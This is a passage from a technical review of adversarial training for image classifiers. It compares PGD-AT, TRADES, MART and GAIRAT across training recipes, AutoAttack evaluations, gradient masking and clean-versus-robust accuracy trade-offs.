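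### Why weight decay affects robust accuracy more than clean accuracy

Across the three common values of weight decay, the PGD-10 accuracy of a WRN-34-10 trained with PGD-AT ranged from 49.45% to 56.60%, while its clean accuracy stayed between 85.87% and 86.14%. Clean accuracy also changed little with weight decay in ordinary training without attacks.

Part of the reason is that clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary an image falls, while robust accuracy requires the boundary to be more than 8/255 away in every direction. A small shift in the boundary can therefore expose many images to attack without changing the model's predictions on the unperturbed images. Pang and colleagues plotted slices through the decision regions around several images, with one axis along the direction of a PGD attack. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the region of correct predictions extended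 further from the image. The slices fit the accuracy figures, but there are too few of them to do more than illustrate the idea.

Overfitting is probably another reason training settings matter. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. Ordinary training gave 0% error on the training images and 10.45% on the test images. Adversarial training gave 0.02% error on attacked training images and 58.92% on attacked test images. The gap between training and test error was more than five times as large under attack, so anything that reduces overfitting has much more room to help.

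They also derived a bound that links this gap to the size of the weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels, and a class with low complexity has less capacity to overfit. For fully connected networks under attack, they prove that the complexity is at most of order

$$M_1 M_2 \cdots M_l \,\times\, h\,(B+\epsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{l\log l}{n}},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the inputs, $h$ is the network's width, $l$ is its depth, $n$ is the number of training images and $M_j$ limits the size of the weights in layer $j$. The limits multiply, so small reductions add up. If weight decay made the weights in each of 19 layers 5% smaller, the product would fall by 62%.

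The bound is far too loose to predict real results, exceeding a billion for the VGG networks tested. Similar bounds for ordinary training contain the same product of weights, so the formula alone doesn't explain why clean accuracy is less sensitive. In the experiments, which are more informative, adversarially trained networks consistently had larger weights than ordinary ones, and raising the weight decay narrowed the gap between training and test performance. It also made the training images harder to fit, and at a weight decay of 0.01 training failed completely.

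Overfitting late in training does not fully explain the effect of weight decay. Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 for the networks with less weight decay, just before they began to overfit. These networks matched the clean accuracy of the default network but were still less robust. Weight decay mattered less in two faster forms of adversarial training that ran for 15 and 24 epochs. Raising it from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added 1.07 and 1.42 points under AutoAttack, compared with 3.47 for PGD-AT.

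The best weight decay depends on the dataset. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani, 2022) searched a range of weight decays for PGD-AT on six datasets. The best was 0.00089 on CIFAR-10, 0.005 on a dataset of flower photographs, and 0.0000005 on SVHN, so the largest of these was 10,000 times the smallest. Pang and colleagues worked only on CIFAR-10 and warn that their conclusions may not carry over to other datasets.

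Other settings seem to need separate tuning for adversarial training too. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) tested 19,208 configurations of networks that began with ordinary training and then switched to adversarial training. Choosing the learning rate, momentum and batch size separately for each phase reduced the error under attack by a relative 5% on average, compared with using the same settings for both. The configurations that gained most had lower learning rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. The runs lasted at most 16 epochs and did not vary weight decay, so the results support separate tuning but are weak evidence about the best settings for a full-length run.

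### Recipes that create a gain and recipes that hide one

The gain that Ghiasi and colleagues report for adaptive weight decay may be inflated by a weak baseline. Their method changes the weight decay penalty at every update to keep it in proportion to the gradient of the loss. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, it reached 50.03% under AutoAttack, 4.84 points better than the 45.19% they got from PGD-AT with the best fixed penalty. But Gowal and colleagues got 50.80% from plain PGD-AT on the same architecture. Unlike Gowal and colleagues, Ghiasi and colleagues used seven attack steps instead of ten, lowered the learning rate smoothly, and held out a tenth of the training images. Adaptive weight decay would have to be tested under the stronger recipe to find out whether it does much more than make up for a recipe that doesn't suit PGD-AT.

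In one CIFAR-100 comparison, the baseline was PGD-AT with ASAM, an optimiser designed to find flat minima. It scored 22.55% under AutoAttack with the weight decay tuned for the previous optimiser, and 26.38% after the weight decay was retuned for ASAM. The adaptive method scored 29.54%, so its lead fell from 7.0 points to 3.2.

Poor training settings can also make a good method look worse than it is. The released TRADES network was trained with a weight decay of 0.0002 and scores 53.08% under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.031. Retrained with 0.0005, TRADES averaged 54.28% at the same radius. At 8/255 it averaged 53.94%, more than any other method without extra data on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, including several published after TRADES. Some of those later methods had beaten the released network by less than a point, and that advantage may have come from how badly the network was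 trained. The later methods might also improve with better settings, but Pang and colleagues did not retrain them.

The same applies to the claim that PGD-AT with a good recipe is as good as TRADES. The better weight decay improved both methods, PGD-AT more than TRADES, but TRADES stayed ahead under AutoAttack on every network Pang and colleagues tested. Improving the recipe for PGD-AT alone would have hidden that lead.

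Many researchers now use the default recipe from this study for every method they compare. Wang and Liu cite it for their schedule, and *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same 110 epochs, learning-rate drops and weight decay throughout. But *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* trains PGD-AT with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate of 0.1, and TRADES with 0.0002 and 0.005. At these settings, weight decay shrinks the weights 50 times as strongly per update for PGD-AT as for TRADES, so those networks' scores are not a reliable ranking of the losses.

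Results can differ between papers even when they share a training recipe. Wang and Liu also train for 110 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005, yet their PGD-AT baseline on ResNet-18 scores 46.74% under AutoAttack, 1.77 points below that of Pang and colleagues. Their TRADES baseline is also lower, by 1.34 points. *Robust Alignment*, which has the same baseline scores as Wang and Liu, doesn't build on the same code as Pang and colleagues. Some detail of the code probably matters more on ResNet-18 than the choice between PGD-AT and TRADES.

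## Whether the gains survive stronger attacks

Even with a matched recipe, a new loss can score higher by making a network harder to attack without making it more robust. The choice of attack can also change how the losses rank. In *Robust Alignment*, MART led under PGD-10 but not under AutoAttack.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein trace many false robustness results to standard PGD's fixed step size and its use of cross-entropy. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, sets its own step size, starting at $2\epsilon$, which is large enough to cross the whole allowed range. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last check and the highest loss found has not improved since. After each halving, the search restarts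 from the best point so far. This lets it explore the allowed region with large steps before refining the best perturbation with smaller ones.

The trouble with cross-entropy comes from its gradient. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $p_i$ its probability and $y$ the true class, the gradient with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

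The probabilities in this sum add up to $1-p_y$, so every term nearly vanishes when the network is very confident. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the gradient's small size would not matter in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds anything below about $10^{-45}$ to zero, and a zero gradient gives PGD no direction to move in.

Suppose a network gives three classes the logits 4, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all its logits by 10 or 100 changes none of its decisions, so its true robustness stays the same.

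| Logits | $1-p_y$ | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.156 | −2 | −0.667 |
| 40, 20, 10 | $2.1\times10^{-9}$ | −20 | −0.667 |
| 400, 200, 100 | $1.4\times10^{-87}$ | −200 | −0.667 |

In the last row, the computer rounds every coefficient in the cross-entropy gradient to zero. The margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one, avoids this problem here because it contains no exponentials. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could mask its gradient too. They therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

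$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{z_{\max}-z_y}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest wrong logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. Rescaling multiplies the top and bottom by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The loss becomes positive only when the network gets the image wrong.

The attack's loss mattered much more than its step size control. Croce and Hein compared attacks with 100 steps and five restarts on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. The best version of ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.00% with cross-entropy and to 48.53% with DLR.

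AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD once with cross-entropy and once with a targeted form of DLR, which tries nine wrong classes. Its third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction. It treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat and moves towards it, using the gradients of the logits rather than of a loss. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image, keeps those that bring the network closer to misclassifying it, and stops after 5,000 queries.

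An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. When the attacks succeed on different images, accuracy under the combination can be lower than under any single attack. One network with an unusual activation function had 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44% accuracy under the four attacks separately, but 18.50% when Croce and Hein combined them.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one network, where it was 0.03 points higher. It fell by more than ten points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. The table shows PGD-AT, TRADES and four other variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

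| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, original | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| PGD-AT, early stopping | 58% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 56.43% | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
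| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 35.41% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

TRADES lost 3.35 points, and the early-stopped PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues lost 4.58. The last four methods, which change the perturbations or labels used in training, lost between 23 and 40 points. The published robust accuracy of all four was higher than that of TRADES, but under AutoAttack they are less robust than the original PGD-AT network.

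Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would not have exposed any of the four. On three of them it did worse than Square Attack, which is a common sign of gradient masking, because an attack that uses gradients should normally beat one that doesn't.

The drops from the published figures are a poor measure of masking because each paper used a different attack. The cross-entropy column is a fairer starting point. Accuracy drops between that column and the full AutoAttack result by 0.71 points for the original PGD-AT network, 2.20 for TRADES and 3.58 for early-stopped PGD-AT. The two PGD-AT drops differ more from each other than either does from the TRADES drop, so how much cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness seems to depend on the recipe or network size as well as the loss.

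The AutoAttack ranking holds only the attack fixed, so it also doesn't show which loss is best. For example, the early-stopped PGD-AT network is slightly ahead of TRADES but is twice as wide. Other CIFAR-10 networks in the ranking range from a ResNet-18 to a wide network with 106 layers, and some used extra training data. AutoAttack can show that a published gain was mostly false, as it did for feature scattering, but attributing the rest of a gain to the loss still requires a comparison under matched training settings.

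### MART and imbalanced gradients

Gowal and colleagues say that MART tends to create "moderate forms of gradient masking" against weak attacks such as PGD-20. In their most extreme example, a WRN-70-16 (a 70-layer wide residual network) trained with MART and extra images scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. They don't give the same pair of figures for another loss. The nearest comparison is a TRADES network with the same architecture, which used weight averaging and a different activation function but no extra images. Its score fell only from 58.22% under a 40-step attack to 57.14% under the strong attacks.

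More typical MART networks lose less accuracy under stronger attacks. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) tested 17 defences with several attacks, including their own margin decomposition attack. The table shows three of the networks they tested at a radius of 8/255.

| Attack | PGD-AT, early stopping | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.52% | 84.92% | 83.62% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 5 restarts | 55.80% | 54.98% | 55.84% |
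| Auto-PGD with untargeted DLR | 54.67% | 53.66% | 52.90% |
| Margin decomposition | 52.94% | 52.74% | 51.50% |
| AutoAttack | 52.34% | 52.54% | 50.94% |

MART ranks narrowly first under PGD but clearly last under AutoAttack. Its accuracy is 4.90 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with drops of 3.46 points for PGD-AT and 2.44 for TRADES. The PGD attack already used 100 steps and five restarts, so running PGD for longer is not enough to correct the ranking. MART's last place may partly reflect its training recipe, since Ma and colleagues used released networks or the original training code. In the matched comparison by Gowal and colleagues, MART was level with TRADES when trained without extra images.

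Ma and colleagues suggest that one reason such attacks fail is what they call imbalanced gradients. An attack on the margin loss, $z_{\max}-z_y$, can succeed by raising the highest wrong logit, lowering the true one, or both. The gradients of these two terms sometimes point in opposite directions, and the attack then follows the larger one, even if the smaller one points to an adversarial example.

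Suppose an input is a single number, 0, and the attacker may move it by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true logit by 3 per unit and the wrong logit by 1 per unit, so the margin loss rises by 2 per unit and the attack moves right until it reaches the limit. If the classifier is still correct there but wrong at −2, the attack misses the error. An attack that maximized only the wrong logit would have moved left and succeeded.

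Margin decomposition uses this idea. For the first 20 steps it follows only one part of the margin loss, switching parts between restarts, and for the remaining 80 it follows the whole loss. On six of the 17 defences, it lowered accuracy more than two points further than the best of four other untargeted attacks. Those six included the four variants that had done badly under AutoAttack.

Three of those four use label smoothing, which Ma and colleagues consider a major cause of the imbalance. Smoothing encourages the network to give all wrong classes similar scores, so the gradient of the highest wrong logit becomes small and the true logit dominates. To test this, they added strong label smoothing to a network trained without attacks. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 10.86%, but margin decomposition still reduced it to 0%.

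It is less clear that imbalanced gradients explain MART's weakness under stronger attacks. Ma and colleagues measured the imbalance by comparing the total size of the gradient where each part dominates. MART's ratio was higher than that of two of the six susceptible defences, yet MART was not one of the six. Margin decomposition beat the best of the other untargeted attacks by 1.40 points on MART, 1.56 on early-stopped PGD-AT and 0.92 on TRADES. If imbalance were MART's particular weakness, one would expect MART to lose clearly more than PGD-AT in this test, but it lost slightly less.

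MART's boosted cross-entropy could still act like label smoothing, because it pushes down the highest-scoring wrong class and so may even out the wrong classes' scores. One could test this by training MART with and without that term and comparing accuracy under PGD and AutoAttack, but Ma and colleagues did not do so.

### How reweighting misled PGD

MART gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong. GAIRAT, the method in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), instead gives more weight to images that are easy to attack. During training it counts how many PGD steps it takes to make the network misclassify each image, and uses this count $\kappa$ as a rough distance from the decision boundary. It then minimises

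$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega(\kappa_i)\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_i),y_i\big),$$

where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered image, $\ell$ is the loss and the weight $\omega$ never rises as $\kappa$ grows. The weights average 1, so extra weight on vulnerable images comes at the expense of the others. The weighting starts only after an initial period of ordinary adversarial training, 30 epochs in one of the paper's experiments, because the distances mean little while the boundary is still forming.

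GAIRAT's motivation is plausible. In PGD-AT, the number of training images that resist the attack rises sharply when the learning rate drops, and these images can outweigh the few that remain vulnerable. GAIRAT had higher error under attack than PGD-AT on training images but lower error on test images, which the paper presents as a reduction in robust overfitting.

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, found that GAIRAT's lead over PGD-AT disappeared after a small change to the PGD attack. They retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 alone, then attacked it with a version of PGD that multiplies the network's logits by 10 while searching for perturbations. The scaling doesn't affect how the perturbed images are classified, since it can't change which class has the highest score.

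| Method | PGD-20, published | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD, 40 steps and 5 restarts, published | Same attack, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Under ordinary PGD-20, GAIRAT leads PGD-AT by 7.03 points. When each method is tested with the version of PGD-20 that lowers its accuracy more, GAIRAT trails by 2.84 points. Hitaj and colleagues note that PGD with 200 very small steps hardly lowers GAIRAT's accuracy, so running PGD for longer would not have revealed this weakness.

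Scaling up the logits weakens the attack on PGD-AT, as expected when the gradient vanishes. GAIRAT seems to have the opposite problem. Its training puts little weight on images that already resist attack, so it may push their logits apart less. If the logits end up close together, the cross-entropy gradient spreads over many wrong classes instead of concentrating on the one whose logit is closest to the true class's.

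For example, suppose the true class has a logit of 0.5 and three wrong classes have 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The strongest wrong class gets only 41% of the gradient's weight on wrong classes. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises its share to 94%, so the attack concentrates on the wrong class the model is most likely to predict. This explanation fits the results, but Hitaj and colleagues did not publish the logits needed to confirm it.

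They did not run AutoAttack on the GAIRAT network trained on CIFAR-10 alone, although they expected it to be vulnerable. Another GAIRAT network, trained with extra images, scored 59% under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues got about the same, 59.45%, from TRADES with extra images under a similarly strong attack, so there is little sign that the reweighting helped.

### When TRADES becomes unstable

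TRADES compares the predictions on clean and altered images, as logit pairing did, which raises the question of whether it can mask gradients in the same way. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* shows that it sometimes does. The paper trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results:

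| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 23.9% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

A researcher who evaluated only with PGD-10 would choose the unstable network because its accuracy is 4.3 points higher, even though it is about half as robust. Early stopping can make this worse, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy favours checkpoints that mask their gradients.

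The paper counts a run as unstable when its accuracy is at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square Attack. The next table shows how many of ten runs were unstable at each setting on CIFAR-100.

| Learning rate and batch size | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=3$ | $\beta=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, batches of 128 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1, batches of 256 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.1, batches of 512 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
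| 0.05, batches of 128 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01, batches of 128 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Low penalty weights, small batches and high learning rates made instability more likely. With the usual weight of 6, only two of the 50 runs were unstable. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs with a weight of 1 was unstable, and none with a weight of 3 or 6 were. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs with a weight of 1 and all three with a weight of 3 were unstable, but none with a weight of 6 were.

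These runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. In a smaller test on CIFAR-100 with learning-rate drops at epochs 100 and 150, all three runs with $\beta = 1$ were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD-10 and 4.8% under AutoAttack. None of the six runs with $\beta = 3$ or $\beta = 6$ was unstable. The paper concludes that researchers should not fully trust TRADES as a baseline without a correction for instability. That seems too strong for the standard settings on CIFAR-10, where the one-point lead over PGD-AT was measured with strong attacks, but it is a fair warning for anyone who lowers $\beta$ to gain clean accuracy on a dataset with many classes.

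The TRADES penalty seems to be part of the cause, because training can lower it either by making the network more robust or by making the loss surface so jagged that the search for a perturbation fails. In unstable runs, accuracy on perturbed training images suddenly rose to match accuracy on clean ones, and sometimes exceeded it, so the search was no longer finding effective perturbations. The gradient of the KL penalty spiked at these moments, while the gradient of the clean-image loss stayed fairly steady.

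To detect the problem during training, the paper measures how far an attack is from having converged:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x \ell(x^k)\big\rangle,$$

where $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps. This estimates how much further the loss could rise if the attack moved to the best remaining point in the allowed region, assuming that the gradient stays the same along the way. A value near zero means that the attack has reached a local maximum or the edge of the region. In unstable runs the value rose sharply while PGD-10 accuracy hardly changed.

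Some runs recovered on their own, usually after a large weight update that briefly lowered clean accuracy. The paper's remedy imitates this by adding random noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever the measure crosses a threshold. It also excludes checkpoints above the threshold from selection. On the previously unstable seeds, this raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 12.9% to 20.0%, level with the regular runs. Since the remedy restores the usual accuracy without exceeding it, instability looks like an occasional training failure, not the source of TRADES's ordinary robustness.

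### Where AutoAttack itself fails

AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and researchers have found networks for which the bound is far too high. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small image-cleaning network in front of a fixed classifier and trained the small network adversarially for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The combined network was fully differentiable, yet it resisted Auto-PGD and FAB. Square Attack was partly effective until they combined three such networks and picked one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble built on adversarially trained classifiers had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an attack designed for the ensemble.

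The random ensemble has little bearing on TRADES or MART, which produce ordinary deterministic networks. RobustBench also does not accept randomised networks. The single networks are more relevant because they show that training can cause severe gradient masking even in a network with no component that obviously blocks gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, says the understanding of gradient masking is still evolving, since no single procedure covers every kind of model.

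In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues found defences that defeat one of the two Auto-PGD losses but not the other. A network trained by defensive distillation, which makes its outputs extremely confident, had 99% accuracy under the cross-entropy version and 0% under DLR. A network with an extra class for rejecting suspicious images had 2% under cross-entropy and 20% under DLR. Its logits were often nearly equal, which made the denominator of DLR tiny. These cases are a good reason to run both versions and count the worst result.

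Pintor and colleagues also checked six published robust networks for signs that their robustness figures were unreliable. One test removes the limit on the perturbation, so adversarial examples must exist and an attack that still fails must be stuck. Auto-PGD got stuck on two to five of ten images for five of the networks, including one trained with the TRADES loss and extra images, and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that these figures are unreliable. But ten images per network is a very small sample, and they did not show that a better attack lowers the figures.

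Other strong attacks have found little that AutoAttack missed on models trained with these losses. When Ma and colleagues replaced two of AutoAttack's four attacks with versions of margin decomposition, accuracy fell by 0.03 points for TRADES, 0.04 for early-stopped PGD-AT and 0.05 for MART. The new ensemble still relied on gradients, so it could miss some of the same weaknesses as AutoAttack. But a missed weakness would have to lower TRADES's accuracy by about a point more than PGD-AT's to cancel its lead, and neither this test nor the extra attacks used by Gowal and colleagues showed any sign of one.

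AutoAttack is more likely to overestimate the robustness of unstable TRADES networks, because most of the accuracy loss there comes from Square Attack, which is limited to 5,000 queries. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts on the network with the unusual activation function, accuracy under that attack fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, although they used only 500 images for the longer test. A longer search might also lower the 10.4% measured for the unstable CIFAR-100 network. RobustBench now flags any network on which Square Attack beats the gradient-based attacks. It would flag the unstable network but not the released TRADES network, on which Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks.

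## Whether the gain is paid for in clean accuracy

TRADES is still about one point more accurate than PGD-AT under strong attacks on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy in those comparisons is one to three points lower. Adversarial training can usually trade some clean accuracy for robust accuracy. TRADES may therefore train better networks, or its usual penalty weight of 6 may only produce a more robust trade-off that PGD-AT could also reach.

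### Trade-off curves and dominance

Each trained network is a point on a graph with clean accuracy on the horizontal axis and robust accuracy under a stated attack on the vertical axis. Varying a setting such as $\beta$, the TRADES penalty weight, moves the point along the method's trade-off curve. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. A better training method has a curve further up and to the right. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) distinguishes moving along a curve from shifting it when it describes TRADES as balancing the two accuracies and extra unlabelled data as pushing "the trade-off frontier outward". In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), on each of two datasets, at least one network trained with the paper's own method beat ordinary adversarial training on both axes.

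Comparing one TRADES network with one PGD-AT network can give almost any verdict, depending on which two are chosen. Under the 20-step attack in the TRADES paper, the TRADES network with $\beta=1$ dominates the original PGD-AT network, but the one with $\beta=6$ does not because its clean accuracy is lower. The early-stopped PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues dominates TRADES at $\beta=6$ but not at $\beta=1$. Papers still tend to test TRADES at only one weight. *SORA* (2026), for example, uses $\beta=6$ in all its experiments.

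### What the penalty weight buys

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, trained TRADES at ten penalty weights as a baseline for their own method. The table shows results for six of those weights and for PGD-AT on the same network.

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta=0.1$ | 84.64% | 16.52% |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 83.69% | 35.27% |
| TRADES, $\beta=3$ | 80.20% | 42.53% |
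| TRADES, $\beta=5$ | 78.39% | 44.40% |
| TRADES, $\beta=9$ | 75.61% | 45.38% |
| TRADES, $\beta=15$ | 72.80% | 44.80% |
| PGD-AT | 80.64% | 42.86% |

As $\beta$ rises, robust accuracy improves less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Between $\beta=1$ and $\beta=3$, it rises about 2.1 points per point lost, but between $\beta=3$ and $\beta=9$ it rises only 0.6. Above 9 both accuracies fall, so the network with $\beta=9$ is better on both measures than all three with higher values.

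PGD-AT beats TRADES at $\beta=3$ by 0.44 points of clean accuracy and 0.33 points of robust accuracy. PGD-AT's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.40 points over three runs, so it is safer to say that PGD-AT lies on the TRADES trade-off curve. Ma, Faghri and colleagues chose $\beta=9$ for their main comparison because it gave the highest accuracy under PGD-20. A comparison at $\beta=9$ alone shows TRADES with 2.5 points more robust accuracy than PGD-AT and 5.0 points less clean accuracy.

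The sweep has serious limits. The network is a small ResNet-10 without batch normalisation, and PGD-AT trains for 200 epochs while TRADES trains for 120. PGD-20 is also a weak attack. Under targeted Auto-PGD, the most damaging of AutoAttack's four attacks here, TRADES's lead at $\beta=9$ shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.3. The paper does not report that result for other values of $\beta$, so the shape of the curve under strong attacks is unknown.

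The same paper also varies MART's penalty weight. Lowering it from 9 to 0.1 raised clean accuracy from 75.88% to 80.82%, close to that of PGD-AT. This makes sense, because MART without its penalty is PGD-AT with a boosted cross-entropy, while TRADES without its penalty is ordinary training on clean images. Under PGD-20, MART is more robust than TRADES at similar clean accuracy, though much of this advantage is probably gradient masking. At a weight of 1, MART has 80.30% clean and 44.10% robust accuracy, both higher than TRADES at $\beta=3$. But at a weight of 9, MART loses 7.4 points of robust accuracy when targeted Auto-PGD replaces PGD-20, while PGD-AT loses 3.9. MART is then only 0.2 points more robust than PGD-AT, with clean accuracy 4.8 points lower.

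Zhang and colleagues' own TRADES sweep on ResNet-18 shows a similar pattern. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.68% to 50.64%. The last step, from 4 to 5, lowered clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raised PGD-20 accuracy by 0.39. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as not very sensitive to $\beta$, but the six-point change in robust accuracy is several times the disputed lead over PGD-AT. On MNIST, an easier task, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

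### The training radius as a dial for PGD-AT

PGD-AT has no penalty weight, but one can train at a larger radius than the test radius. This pushes the decision boundary further from each image, which should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues tried this with their usual recipe and strong attacks, testing every network at 8/255.

| Method and training radius | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
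|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT, 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| PGD-AT, 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| PGD-AT, 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |

On CIFAR-10 alone, PGD-AT at 9.6/255 is 0.86 points to the right of TRADES on the graph and 0.10 points lower, so neither dominates. Both differences are smaller than the spread between repeated runs of the baseline. Both TRADES and PGD-AT at 9.6/255 dominate PGD-AT at 8.8/255. A larger radius shouldn't raise clean accuracy, so the 8.8/255 run was probably unlucky.

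With the extra images, the gap between the two methods is larger. TRADES has 0.68 points higher robust accuracy than PGD-AT trained at 9.6/255 and 1.03 points lower clean accuracy, so again neither is better on both. Raising PGD-AT's radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 1.54 points and raised its robust accuracy by only 0.36 points, almost all of it in the first of the two increases. A still larger radius would therefore probably not bring PGD-AT to TRADES's robust accuracy of 59.45%, although three settings are too few to be sure.

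When trained on CIFAR-10 alone, the version of TRADES that searches for perturbations with cross-entropy dominates standard TRADES. Compared with PGD-AT at 9.6/255, it is 0.95 points more robust, about four times the run-to-run spread in robustness, and its clean accuracy is 0.59 points lower, well within the run-to-run spread in clean accuracy. This is some evidence that the TRADES update does more than move a network along PGD-AT's curve of robustness against clean accuracy. But with the extra images, the two methods are within 0.3 points of each other on both measures.

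Gowal and colleagues say that larger radii did not help TRADES in the same way, possibly because its loss already controls the trade-off, but they give no figures. Changes to the training recipe can also shift the trade-off curve. For example, PGD-AT with weight averaging dominates standard TRADES without it.

### Mixing clean and adversarial loss

PGD-AT also has a simpler dial. Training can include the clean images, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

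$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $x$ the clean image and $x'$ the altered one. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives PGD-AT, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) describes adversarial training in this general form and notes that each value of $\lambda$ fixes one trade-off.

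*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) writes the mixed loss as the clean loss plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the adversarial and clean losses, which gives the formula above after collecting terms. Replacing that difference with the KL divergence between the predictions for the clean and altered images gives TRADES. The mixed loss is therefore a natural baseline for TRADES, since it also uses both kinds of image but compares the predictions for both with the true label.

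Zhang and colleagues retrained a network with the loss of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, which is a mixed loss of this kind. TRADES at $\beta=1$ beats it by more than three points on both clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20. This is weak evidence for the TRADES penalty, because the PGD-AT network that Zhang and colleagues trained for their black-box tests also beats the mixed network on both measures. Adding clean images to PGD-AT should raise clean accuracy, so the mixed network may have come from a poor checkpoint or had a badly chosen weight. The comparison also relies on a single mixed network and a weak attack.

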